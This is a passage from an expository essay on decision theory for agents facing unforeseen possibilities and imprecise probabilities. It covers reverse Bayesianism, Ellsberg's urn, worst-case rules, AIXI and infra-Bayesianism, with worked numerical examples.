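The odds between Bob and the landlord should stay even, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6. In the coin case, the odds between heads and tails should stay even, so the odds between heads and the lion have to change. The two cases start with the same probabilities in the same arrangement but need opposite treatment, so no rule that depends only on the old probabilities can get both right. If you apply reverse Bayesianism to every old proposition at once, you cannot give the new possibility any probability. For example,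 "Bob" and "a tenant" started out equally likely, so they would have to stay equally likely, and the probability of another tenant would be zero.

Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes towards possibilities that have not consciously occurred to them. For example, a first-time guest at a small flat that looks like shared accommodation would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant, but a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so their different reactions must come from something they already believed less explicitly. This is plausible for familiar things such as tenants and coins, but Mahtani leaves aside radically new concepts, which matter most for an agent at the frontier of science.

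Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives examples in which a new possibility is a reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had not thought of. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because a party would also explain what you saw. Similarly, Einstein's special theory of relativity changed how likely physicists thought it was that everyone would measure the same speed of light.

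A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps, in which you first add the party as a possibility while keeping the old odds, and then revise the odds. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing new happens between the steps to justify the revision. They argue that a discovery can change how old propositions relate to each other, so there is no general way to separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead has the agent first revise its list of possibilities and then extend its beliefs to the new list. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first step before any rule for the second. That seems right for the coin, where the answer depends on recognising that Stonehenge is a kind of tails and not a third way for the coin to land.

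Other proposals loosen the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out some of the old possibilities. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several candidate priors and acts on the one it trusts most. The agent applies reverse Bayesianism to every prior and to its confidence in each. If its confidence was almost evenly divided, a discovery can lead it to trust a different prior most, and an observer will see the odds between the old possibilities change suddenly.

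*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the weakest version, which is probably also the easiest to defend. In its example, a patient may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants and that tests have ruled out the second. The patient can first divide the probability of C between the variants however he likes, say 1/8 each, and then update as usual. A rises to 4/7, B rises to 2/7, and the remaining variant of C has 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, because the doctor's news did not bear on either.

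This method depends on the news leaving at least one old possibility intact. If every old possibility is partly compatible with a discovery and partly not, the agent can end up with any beliefs, except that it must still rule out whatever it had considered impossible. Piermont describes this kind of learning as a paradigm shift. An agent could therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms both before and after a scientific revolution, and a forecaster who knew its earlier beliefs could still predict very little about its later ones.

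### Betting on something new

Anyone who has made a few discoveries has reason to expect more. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) models a person who knows there are things she has not thought of and bets on finding them.

Suppose an agent draws objects one at a time from a source it knows nothing about, as a naturalist might when collecting beetles on an unexplored island. Before the naturalist has seen any species, she cannot have beliefs about a particular one, but she can wonder whether the second beetle will be the same species as the first. Three draws have five possible patterns: all three beetles match, all three differ, or exactly two match, which can happen in three ways. She can list these patterns without being able to name any species, and use them as the states in an expected-utility calculation.

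Statisticians had already developed a formula for predicting undiscovered species. If T draws have produced K different kinds, the probability that the next one is new is

P(new) = (αK + θ)/(T + θ),

and the probability that it belongs to a particular kind seen n times is

P(that kind) = (n − α)/(T + θ).

A higher θ means that she expects more novelty from the start. The other parameter, α, is at least 0 and less than 1, and it determines how much each past novelty raises her expectation of another. (θ must also be greater than −α.)

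Suppose α is 0.5 and θ is 1, and she has seen ten beetles from four species, with four from the first, three from the second, two from the third and one from the fourth.

| The next beetle | Probability | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| A new species | 3/11 | 27 |
| The species seen four times | 3.5/11 | 32 |
| The species seen three times | 2.5/11 | 23 |
| The species seen twice | 1.5/11 | 14 |
| The species seen once | 0.5/11 | 5 |

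The chance that the twelfth beetle is a new species rises to 3.5/12, or 29 per cent, if the eleventh is new, and falls to 25 per cent if the eleventh is familiar. The odds between the two most common species stay at 7 to 5 when a new species appears, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

She can also predict how many species she will find. Before the first draw, she expects about 5.4 species among the first ten beetles. If α is 0 and θ is 1, the formula becomes a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, and she expects about 2.9. Under that rule, the chance of a new species after ten draws is 1/11, regardless of how many species she has found.

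Schipper shows which choices would reveal that someone has beliefs of this form. There are five conditions:

- Whatever pattern she has seen so far, her preferences among bets satisfy the axioms of expected utility, including completeness.
- She is indifferent between bets on patterns with the same group sizes. For example, "the first two match and the third differs" is worth as much to her as "the first differs and the last two match".
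- She does not rule out any pattern in advance.
- The value she puts on a bet that a known kind will come up depends only on how often she has seen it and how many draws she has made.
- The value she puts on a bet that something new will come up depends only on how many kinds she has seen and how many draws she has made.

Schipper proves that if someone meets the first condition, she meets the other four if and only if her beliefs follow the formula. An observer can then work out α and θ from two of her bets. Suppose she has drawn one beetle of one species and then two of another, and that she values money in proportion to the amount. She would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next beetle is of a new species, and up to 12.5 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is of the first species. Only α = 0.5 and θ = 1 fit both prices.

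This is a counterexample to the idea that nobody can have coherent beliefs about things they have not conceived. It also answers Villarreal's complaint that the range of inputs is unknown, at least for an agent in the naturalist's position, whose bets do not depend on knowing the range. The model assumes completeness, so it shows that such an agent can be coherent but not that it must be.

The condition about group sizes is the hardest to apply to science. It is reasonable if she makes every draw in the same way. But a naturalist who starts using a microscope will find new species at a rate she would not have expected from her earlier draws, and an advanced AI that improves its own methods would often be in the same position. The formula also implies that new species become rare, though they never stop appearing. With the parameters above, before she draws any beetles, she gives the thousandth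 only a 3.6 per cent chance of being a new species.

Science may not run out of novelty in this way. In a later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) let the probability of further discoveries fall, rise or stay the same after each discovery. For example, mapping a new region of the Earth left explorers with fewer regions to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA answered some questions and opened up many others. An agent whose sense of its own ignorance never shrinks has to believe there will always be more to discover, which is close to how Hughes and colleagues describe an open-ended system. Karni and Vierø's agent can have that belief and still maximise expected utility.

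### The value of an unknown outcome

An expected-utility maximiser needs a utility for "something new" as well as a probability. Suppose the naturalist can spend the day collecting beetles or do other work worth 5. A familiar species is worth 4 to her, and a new one is worth u. With a 3/11 chance of a new species, collecting is worth (8 × 4 + 3u)/11, so she should collect only if u is more than about 7.7. To decide, she has to value a species about which she knows nothing except that it is new.

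Karni and Vierø show how the agent's choices could reveal such a value. They add a result called "none of the above" to the list of known results. A bet can include this result only in states where someone discovers something new, because otherwise nobody could deliver it. The agent then compares two promises that apply only if there is a discovery. One gives her whatever is discovered, and the other gives her a gamble between the best and worst results she knows. On a scale where the worst known result has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, the unknown result has a utility of 0.7 for her if she is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best result. Its utility is above 1 if she prefers it to the best known result.

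This works only if her comparison does not depend on what she would receive if there were no discovery. Karni and Vierø prove that, given this assumption and the usual axioms, a single probability distribution and a single utility function fit all her choices. The utility function includes a value for the unknown.

Their example is a captain's choice between two routes from Spain to India. He knows the route around the Cape of Good Hope well enough to be sure that he will either arrive or sink. Nobody has tried sailing west. To add some numbers, let arriving have a utility of 1 and sinking 0, and let the Cape route have an 80 per cent chance of success. Sailing west has a 40 per cent chance of reaching India, a 40 per cent chance of sinking and a 20 per cent chance of something he has not imagined, with utility u. Its expected utility is 0.4 + 0.2u, compared with 0.8 for the Cape route, so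 he should sail west only if u is more than 2, which is more than twice the utility of reaching India.

Karni and Vierø interpret u as a measure of fear or excitement. This is a strange basis for a decision with large consequences, though it may describe a captain's feelings well. The same number has to cover a continent, a sea monster and a new disease, and if the captain finds one of them, its actual utility may be very different from u. The theorem shows that a coherent captain has some u, but it doesn't determine what u should be.

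The same method partly remedies the problem of Savage's small worlds. A traveller choosing a route may worry that she has overlooked an outcome she would recognise at once if someone mentioned it. Karni and Vierø suggest that she give a probability and a utility to "something relevant I have left out". For small decisions she may have a good idea of both, since she has overlooked things before and knows how much worse off it usually left her.

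*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that learn about cause and effect. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start breeding cobras to collect the money, some escape, and the number of snakes goes up. In the formal version, the governor expects the bounty to raise his utility from −2 to −1, but it falls to −5. Because he is certain that his model is right, he sees no point in testing it first.

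A more cautious agent could allow for the possibility that its model is wrong. Halpern and colleagues let ξ(a) be the agent's probability that action a will lead to something its model cannot explain, and v* the value it puts on such a surprise. If W(a) is the value it calculates from the possibilities it knows about, including what it might learn, the action is worth

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · W(a).

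For example, suppose a routine procedure is worth 6 by the agent's own model and has a 1 per cent chance of a surprise, while an experiment is worth 4 and has a 30 per cent chance. If v* is 10, the procedure has an expected value of 6.04 and the experiment 5.8, so the agent should choose the procedure. If v* is 12, the procedure has an expected value of 6.06 and the experiment 6.4, so the agent should experiment. The two are equal when v* is about 10.8.

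This gives a coherent agent a reason to explore beyond its own model, which the agent with a dogmatic prior lacked. But Halpern and colleagues assume ξ and v* rather than derive them. They describe v* as the agent's best guess at the value of a paradigm shift. v* is also the same for every action, although a surprise in a virus laboratory is likely to be worse than a surprise in a library.

The economist David Kreps approached the problem through the value of keeping options open. Someone who does not know what she will want next year may pay to keep two options instead of one. Suppose a laboratory can keep one of two instruments for free, or both at a cost of 1. There are two equally likely situations. In one, the first instrument is worth 10 and the second nothing, and in the other the values are reversed. Keeping one instrument is worth 5 on average, and keeping both is worth 9 after the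 cost. Kreps showed in 1979 that if a person's preferences among sets of options meet certain conditions, she behaves as if she had a list of situations like these and expected to pick the best option in each. He later suggested that the list could stand in for contingencies she cannot foresee. She may have only a vague sense that flexibility will be useful, but an observer can still construct the list from her choices.

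An agent of this kind only has to judge that more options will leave it better able to respond, not whether the unknown is good or bad. Keeping options open is probably the most practical advice in this literature for an agent that expects surprises. It does not help with a choice such as whether to search for alien life, where the search itself may cause the surprise and there may be no chance to respond. The agent must also already be able to name the options. Karni and Vierø make a related point about a later model of this type by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in which the states are preferences that the agent might turn out to have. Those states resolve the agent's uncertainty about its own tastes, but not about what its acts will lead to.

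### When a surprise changes what a bet is worth

All these models measure beliefs and values through bets, and a bet is a good measure only if the prize keeps its value. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, argues that unforeseen events undermine this condition. A rational person may refuse to bet on either side of a question because she worries what the bet would mean if something unexpected happened.

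Suppose a stranger offers the cook two tickets at 45 cents each. One pays a dollar if the egg is good, and the other pays a dollar if it is rotten. Exactly one of them should pay, so buying both would normally bring a ten-cent profit. But if she gives a 15 per cent chance to some unforeseen event that would make both tickets worthless, the pair is worth only 85 cents to her, and she should keep her 90 cents. An observer who had not allowed for such an event would think that her beliefs were incoherent.

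Bordley concludes that Dutch book arguments do not apply when unforeseen events are possible. A defender of expected utility can answer that "there is a catch" is one more state, and that the cook is coherent once an observer includes it. This answer works for the tickets because she knows how a catch would affect them, even if she does not know what the catch would be. It works less well if the catch could also change the value of everything else she owns, including the 90 cents.

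Bordley argues against the common assumption that an unforeseen event would leave every option equally good, which would let people ignore such events when they choose. He does not regard his argument as a refutation of Bayesian theory. He proposes that the agent estimate an option's utility in an unforeseen event from the foreseen events that most resemble it. The agent ranks the characteristics that matter to it, finds the foreseen events that share the most important ones, and averages the option's utilities in those events. If there are two such events, and the option has a utility of 10 in one and 4 in the other, its utility in the unforeseen event is 7.

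Columbus might have done fairly well with this method, since an unexpected landfall resembles reaching India in that the crew are alive and ashore. But the agent has to know in advance which characteristics will matter, and a discovery may reveal one it had not considered. Karni and Vierø mention that Europeans also discovered syphilis as a result of the voyages. A captain who judged landfalls by their resemblance to known ports would not have taken the disease into account.

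Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who works on decisions with long-term consequences, made a stronger, philosophical version of the objection in 2025. He argued that unawareness leaves the value of acts indeterminate. This could happen in the alien example, where a 1 per cent chance of a result the scientist had not imagined was enough to decide whether she should search. If she has no reason to assign one value to that result rather than another, she also has no reason to favour either the search or her other research, which leaves her with a preferential gap between them.

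She could try to learn the value of surprises from experience, as the naturalist learned how often they occur. This is the best reply, but experience is a less reliable guide to values than to frequencies. Suppose the naturalist's four species turned out to be worth 2, −1, 3 and 40, the last because it led to a new drug. The average is 11, which is above the 7.7 that would justify another day of collecting. Without the last species, the average is about 1.3. One exceptional discovery therefore decides whether another day is justified, and the most important surprise may not have happened yet. She could not have a track record for an event that could end the experiment altogether, such as an invasion, because she would not be there afterwards to record it.

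Villarreal's argument from unknown inputs therefore fails as a claim about probability, since an agent can coherently believe that something new will turn up without knowing what it might be. His doubts about value are harder to answer. An agent can stay coherent by choosing a utility for the unknown and using it consistently, but where experience is a poor guide, that choice may be arbitrary and may also determine what the agent does. An agent that declined to choose one would have incomplete preferences because of what it does not know. Villarreal needed this link between unknown inputs and incompleteness but did not supply it.

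## What to do when no single probability is justified

An agent may list every possibility and still have no good reason to give each one a precise probability. Villarreal's scientist has thought of an alien invasion, but she has no evidence to settle whether its chance is 0.001 or 0.002. Expected utility theory requires her to choose as if she had picked a number. Decision theorists have developed other rules, and one of them still puts every option in a single ranking.

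### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. In the version in *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014), an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble at random, and a winning bet pays a dollar.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
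| I | $1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| II | 0 | $1 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $1 | 0 | $1 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | 0 | $1 | $1 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, because they know their chances with I and IV. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II means r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the pattern, since every bet has the same two outcomes, a dollar or nothing.

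The pattern violates Savage's axiom known as the sure-thing principle. Bets I and II pay the same if the marble is yellow, and so do III and IV, so the yellow outcome should not affect either choice. Without the yellow column, III is identical to I, and IV is identical to II.

Many experiments have found these preferences, though some suggest they are rarer than researchers used to think. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people are suspicious out of habit, because in ordinary life someone who offers a bet may have rigged it. An expected-utility maximiser with that suspicion could make the same choices. But a person who believes the urn is not rigged may also choose this way after careful thought, and then it is less obvious that she is making a mistake.

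### The worst-case rule

A credal set for the urn contains every distribution in which red has a probability of 1/3 and blue and yellow share the other 2/3. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that uses the whole set. The agent works out an option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure. It then chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, the value of an act f is

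min E_P[u(f)],

where the minimum is over all distributions P in the credal set. The four bets have worst-case values of 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the rule produces the common choices.

An agent that follows this rule has complete, transitive and continuous preferences, but it can violate independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with an option that is equally good in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case value of 0. If a fair coin decides between them, the agent wins with probability 1/3 however many of the 60 marbles are blue, so it prefers the coin toss to either bet. An expected-utility maximiser that was indifferent between the two bets would value the coin toss the same as either bet.

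The rule also affects the prices an agent will pay. In an example from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), an agent can buy a ticket worth 100 if an event happens, or one worth 100 if it does not. If the event's probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, the agent will pay at most 20 for the first ticket and at most 40 for the second. These maximum prices add up to 60, whereas an expected-utility maximiser's would add up to 100.

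### The search for alien life

With the figures used earlier, the scientist's search is worth 7 if the chance of an invasion is 0.001 and 2 if it is 0.002. Her other research is worth 5 in either case. If her credal set covers that whole range, the search is worth 2 in the worst case, so she does the other research.

The worst-case rule answers part of Villarreal's argument, because it gives the search a single place in her ranking without picking a probability from the range. It also avoids the problem with weighting all outcomes equally, because dividing peaceful contact into six kinds does not change the result.

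Villarreal could reply that the agent still has to guess the range, and the result does depend heavily on that guess. If the chance of an invasion could be anything from 0 to 0.0015, the search would be worth between 4.5 and 12, and the rule would still reject it.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a less decisive rule, under which an agent ranks one option above another only if it is better under every distribution in the agent's credal set. Under this rule, the scientist has a preferential gap between the search and the research, because the search is better at one end of the range and worse at the other.

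The two rules can describe the same person, as Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) show in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. Bewley's rule describes the preferences she could convince others to accept. To choose when she has no such preference, she needs a complete ranking, which she can defend as long as nobody can convince her that it is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given some standard axioms, she will use the worst-case rule if her choices never contradict the preferences she can justify to others and she takes an option of known value unless she can justify preferring the uncertain one.

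Gilboa and colleagues call the second condition much more demanding. One way to relax it is to take the worst case over only part of the credal set. If the scientist ignored chances above 0.0013, the search would be worth at least 5.5 and she would choose it. But she would then need a reason to set the cutoff at 0.0013, which is hardly easier to find than a reason for a precise probability.

### Abandoning a plan

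An agent that applies the worst-case rule to one choice at a time can miss a certain gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a pair of bets like those Adam Elga used in 2010 to argue for precise probabilities. Both bets are on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet has a worst-case value of −10, so the agent refuses A and then B, although accepting both would have earned it 5 for certain. An agent that knows both offers are coming can instead apply the rule to policies that cover both bets, and it will then accept both.

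Comparing policies is not enough if the agent later refuses to carry out the one it chose. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, describe a two-stage version of Ellsberg's problem. When this version is applied to the urn with 90 marbles, the agent receives a dollar if the marble is yellow. If it is not yellow, the agent learns this, chooses red or blue, and receives a dollar if it is right.

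Before the draw, planning to choose blue amounts to bet IV, with a guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning. Planning to choose red amounts to bet III, with a worst-case chance of 1/3. The agent therefore plans to choose blue.

Suppose the agent then learns that the marble is not yellow, and updates every distribution in its credal set. If the urn has 60 blue marbles, red now has a probability of 1/3; if it has none, red is certain. The probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of blue between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan and chooses red. The plan had seemed safe because fewer blue marbles would have meant more yellow ones, which also paid, but the marble can no longer be yellow.

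This can make the agent follow a dominated strategy. Suppose a switch starts at red and moving it costs a cent. The agent pays a cent to move it to blue before the draw, and another cent to move it back if the marble is not yellow. The agent would have done better to leave the switch alone, whatever the colour of the marble.

An agent that foresaw its change of mind would keep the first cent, but it might spend money to avoid free information. If it can bet on blue or yellow before hearing the news, it has a guaranteed 2/3 chance of a dollar. If it hears the news first, it will choose red, which gives only a 1/3 chance in the worst case. It would therefore pay as much as a third of a dollar to avoid the news, whereas by Good's theorem an expected-utility maximiser would pay nothing.

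Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat this aversion to information as a reason to doubt that the Ellsberg choices are rational. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent's real motive is commitment, since it would not object to the news if it could first bind itself to blue.

One remedy is therefore to make the agent stick to its policy. Hanany and Klibanoff do this by having the agent update only the distributions that support its plan. In the urn example, it can keep the distributions with at least 30 blue marbles, under which blue has a worst-case probability of 1/2 and red 1/3. The drawback is that its beliefs depend on payoffs it can no longer receive. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to choose red, and after the same news it would have kept the distributions with at most 30 blue marbles. Thornley's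 rule has a similar drawback, because it makes an agent's choices depend on options it once turned down.

Another remedy is to restrict which credal sets an agent may have. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, proved that a worst-case agent's preferences are consistent over time exactly when its set is "rectangular" and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. A rectangular set contains every distribution formed by combining any probabilities the agent allows for its next observation with any it allows for what follows.

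The original set for the urn is not rectangular. It allows yellow a probability of up to 2/3, and it allows red a probability as low as 1/3 once yellow is ruled out. A rectangular set must also allow the combination of these, which gives red a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although the agent knows that a third of the marbles are red. In the enlarged set, red's probability runs from 1/9 to 1. Planning to choose blue now has a worst-case value of 0, while planning to choose red still has 1/3. The agent therefore plans to choose red and does so, but it is consistent only because the enlarged set ignores the one proportion it knew.

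The dispute continues. Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments define consistency over time incorrectly, and that a better definition removes the conflict.

A very wide credal set also prevents learning. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent sees evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true. The range narrows to between 0.5 and about 0.99. But a range that starts at 0 to 1 stays at 0 to 1, because some distributions in the set give the hypothesis a probability so close to 0 that even strong evidence leaves it close to 0. An agent that wants to learn must therefore rule out some distributions before seeing any evidence.

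### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Credal sets may be useful even for AIXI, which has a prior over every computable environment. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that eventually stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter consider two ways to interpret the missing probability.

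Suppose the next percept is a single bit. The agent's hypotheses give 0 and 1 a probability of 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 unassigned. The agent gets a utility of 10 if the bit is 0 and 4 if it is 1.

If the missing 0.2 is the chance that the agent dies, the agent needs a utility for histories that end in its death. If that utility is 0, its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.6. If the missing 0.2 represents ignorance, it could be divided between the two bits in any way. The agent then has a credal set in which the probability that the bit is 0 ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and its worst-case expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4.

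Wyeth and Hutter calculate this value with the Choquet integral, which starts from the lowest possible utility and weights each further increase by the probability that the agent's hypotheses definitely assign to getting it. Here the agent is sure of at least 4 and has a definite probability of 0.4 of getting 6 more, so the total is 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4. When probabilities are missing in this way and utilities are bounded, the Choquet integral equals the worst-case expected utility.

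The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, an agent repeatedly chooses action 1 or action 2, for a reward of 1 or 2 respectively. Whenever it chooses action 2, there is a probability of 1/2 that its predictions end before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With action 2, the chance of still being there also halves each time, so always choosing it is worth

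2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3.

An agent that interprets the missing probability as death should choose action 1. An agent that interprets it as ignorance assumes the worst rewards that could follow, but no reward in this environment is below 1. Always choosing action 2 is then worth at least 1, plus 1/3 for the extra rewards the agent can count on, for a total of 4/3, so it should choose action 2. Although this agent is pessimistic, it takes the risk because it considers no reward below 1. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the value would be 2/3 again. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives the usual value for AIXI whenever rewards are never negative and can be 0.

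They also prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and pressing it at step t yields a reward of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press eventually, but pressing one step later always yields a larger reward.

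Wyeth and Hutter's computability result concerns values that a program can approximate with estimates that rise towards the right answer, with no way to know how close they are. If a non-negative, continuous utility function can be approximated this way, so can the Choquet value of the best policy. This may not be possible for the value under the death interpretation, for instance when rewards can be negative. The advantage is modest, because the exact values remain uncomputable and the result does not directly improve existing approximations to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter also say that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

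This version of AIXI still fits expected utility theory. In the example with one bit, an agent could treat the missing 0.2 as a chance of death and give death a utility of 4, the same as the worse bit. Its expected utility would again be 6.4. In general, a Choquet value is the expected utility of an agent that gives each broken-off history the utility of its worst continuation. A policy that is best for such an agent at the start also remains best later, except after histories with probability zero.

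### Infra-Bayesianism

A real agent cannot consider as many hypotheses as AIXI, so the truth may not be among them. A Bayesian agent may then become confident in a false hypothesis and act badly. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), the learning theorist Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor proposed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world precisely and leave the rest unspecified. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe people's behaviour only with a set of distributions. It can weight its hypotheses with an ordinary prior, but it assumes the worst about whatever each hypothesis leaves unspecified.

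Infra-Bayesian agents also have an update rule that prevents the change of plan in the urn example. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent keeps a record of what the ruled-out possibilities were worth under each distribution. The table applies this rule to an agent that planned to choose blue and has learned that the marble is not yellow.

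| Marbles in the urn | Recorded value of yellow | Total for choosing red | Total for choosing blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 60 yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 |
| 30 red, 60 blue | 0 | 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| Worst case | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent still chooses blue. Like Hanany and Klibanoff's method, this makes it commit to its policy but also lets impossible payoffs influence its choice.

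Appel and Kosoy study how well an agent can learn with partial hypotheses. They measure its regret, which here means how much less it earns than the best action would guarantee if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. In one setting, the agent goes through T episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they prove that its total regret can be kept to about

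H√(S³AT).

An earlier bound grew in proportion to T^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound is about 10 times as large, and the earlier one about 22 times as large. The average regret per episode shrinks towards zero under both.

These bounds hold only if at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses is true, which is a much weaker requirement than a complete and correct description of the world. The standard is also fairly low, since *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that a worst-case value is easier to match than the best choice in hindsight. But Appel and Kosoy point out that in some of these environments, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their own standard also rises in a friendlier world. If several hypotheses are true, the agent learns to earn at least about as much as the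 most optimistic of them guarantees. The main practical obstacle is that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on small problems. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a "risky" world, the second arm also sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent started with one.

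| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its caution lost it as much reward as pulling the worse arm 99 times.

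In another test, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and either probability could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the arm that guaranteed at least a 0.4 chance of a reward, and it would have done so even if the other arm had kept giving rewards more often. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the other arm look attractive. But a scientist who treated every unexplored subject this way would discover very little. To discover more, a worst-case agent needs hypotheses that let it learn which risks are worth taking.

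### Fixed goals without expected utility

A worst-case agent can have a fixed goal even though it does not maximise ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the agent's preferences determine its credal set and its utility function, apart from the function's zero point and unit. When the agent learns something, it updates the credal set and keeps the same utility function. For example, the agent that switched from blue to red wanted a dollar both before and after the switch.

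Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals also applies to a worst-case agent, which can expect a successor with different goals to guarantee it less of what it now wants. But the agent may still have a reason to rewrite its decision rule to serve the same goal better, because its future choices can conflict with its present plans. In the urn example, the agent would pay up to a third of a dollar before the draw to stop itself from switching to red later.

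Even if Villarreal is right that a superintelligence would lack justified probabilities and have incoherent preferences, it could still have fixed goals. But to predict its choices, a forecaster would need to know how it handles uncertainty as well as what its goals are. Two scientists with the same utilities would make opposite choices about the alien search if one considered invasion chances of up to 0.002 and the other only up to 0.0013.

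## Whether an agent that is part of its world can rank outcomes

Expected utility and the worst-case rule both require an agent to know what each option is worth under each distribution it considers. A real agent has to work this out with a brain or a computer that is a small part of the world it is trying to predict. Unlike AIXI, it cannot store a complete description of that world or derive all the consequences of the description it has.

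### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only on a screen and acts on only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he can be unsure only about which game it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

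Emmy is playing real life. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and other things can change those parts. She is smaller than the world, so she can't fit a complete model of it in her head, especially since the model would have to include her head. The world may also contain copies of her, or people who can predict what she will do.

Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy an embedded agent and Alexei a dualistic one. AIXI is dualistic because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable.

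Emmy cannot simply follow the standard reply to Villarreal and rank policies, because she would have to choose one at the start, when she knows least and may be least able to calculate. Demski and Garrabrant raise this problem for updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. This advice makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, but an embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities later.

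### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A prior satisfies realizability if it gives the true world a probability above zero. AIXI's prior does so in any computable world. Emmy's may not, because she is part of her world and can only model smaller worlds in full detail.

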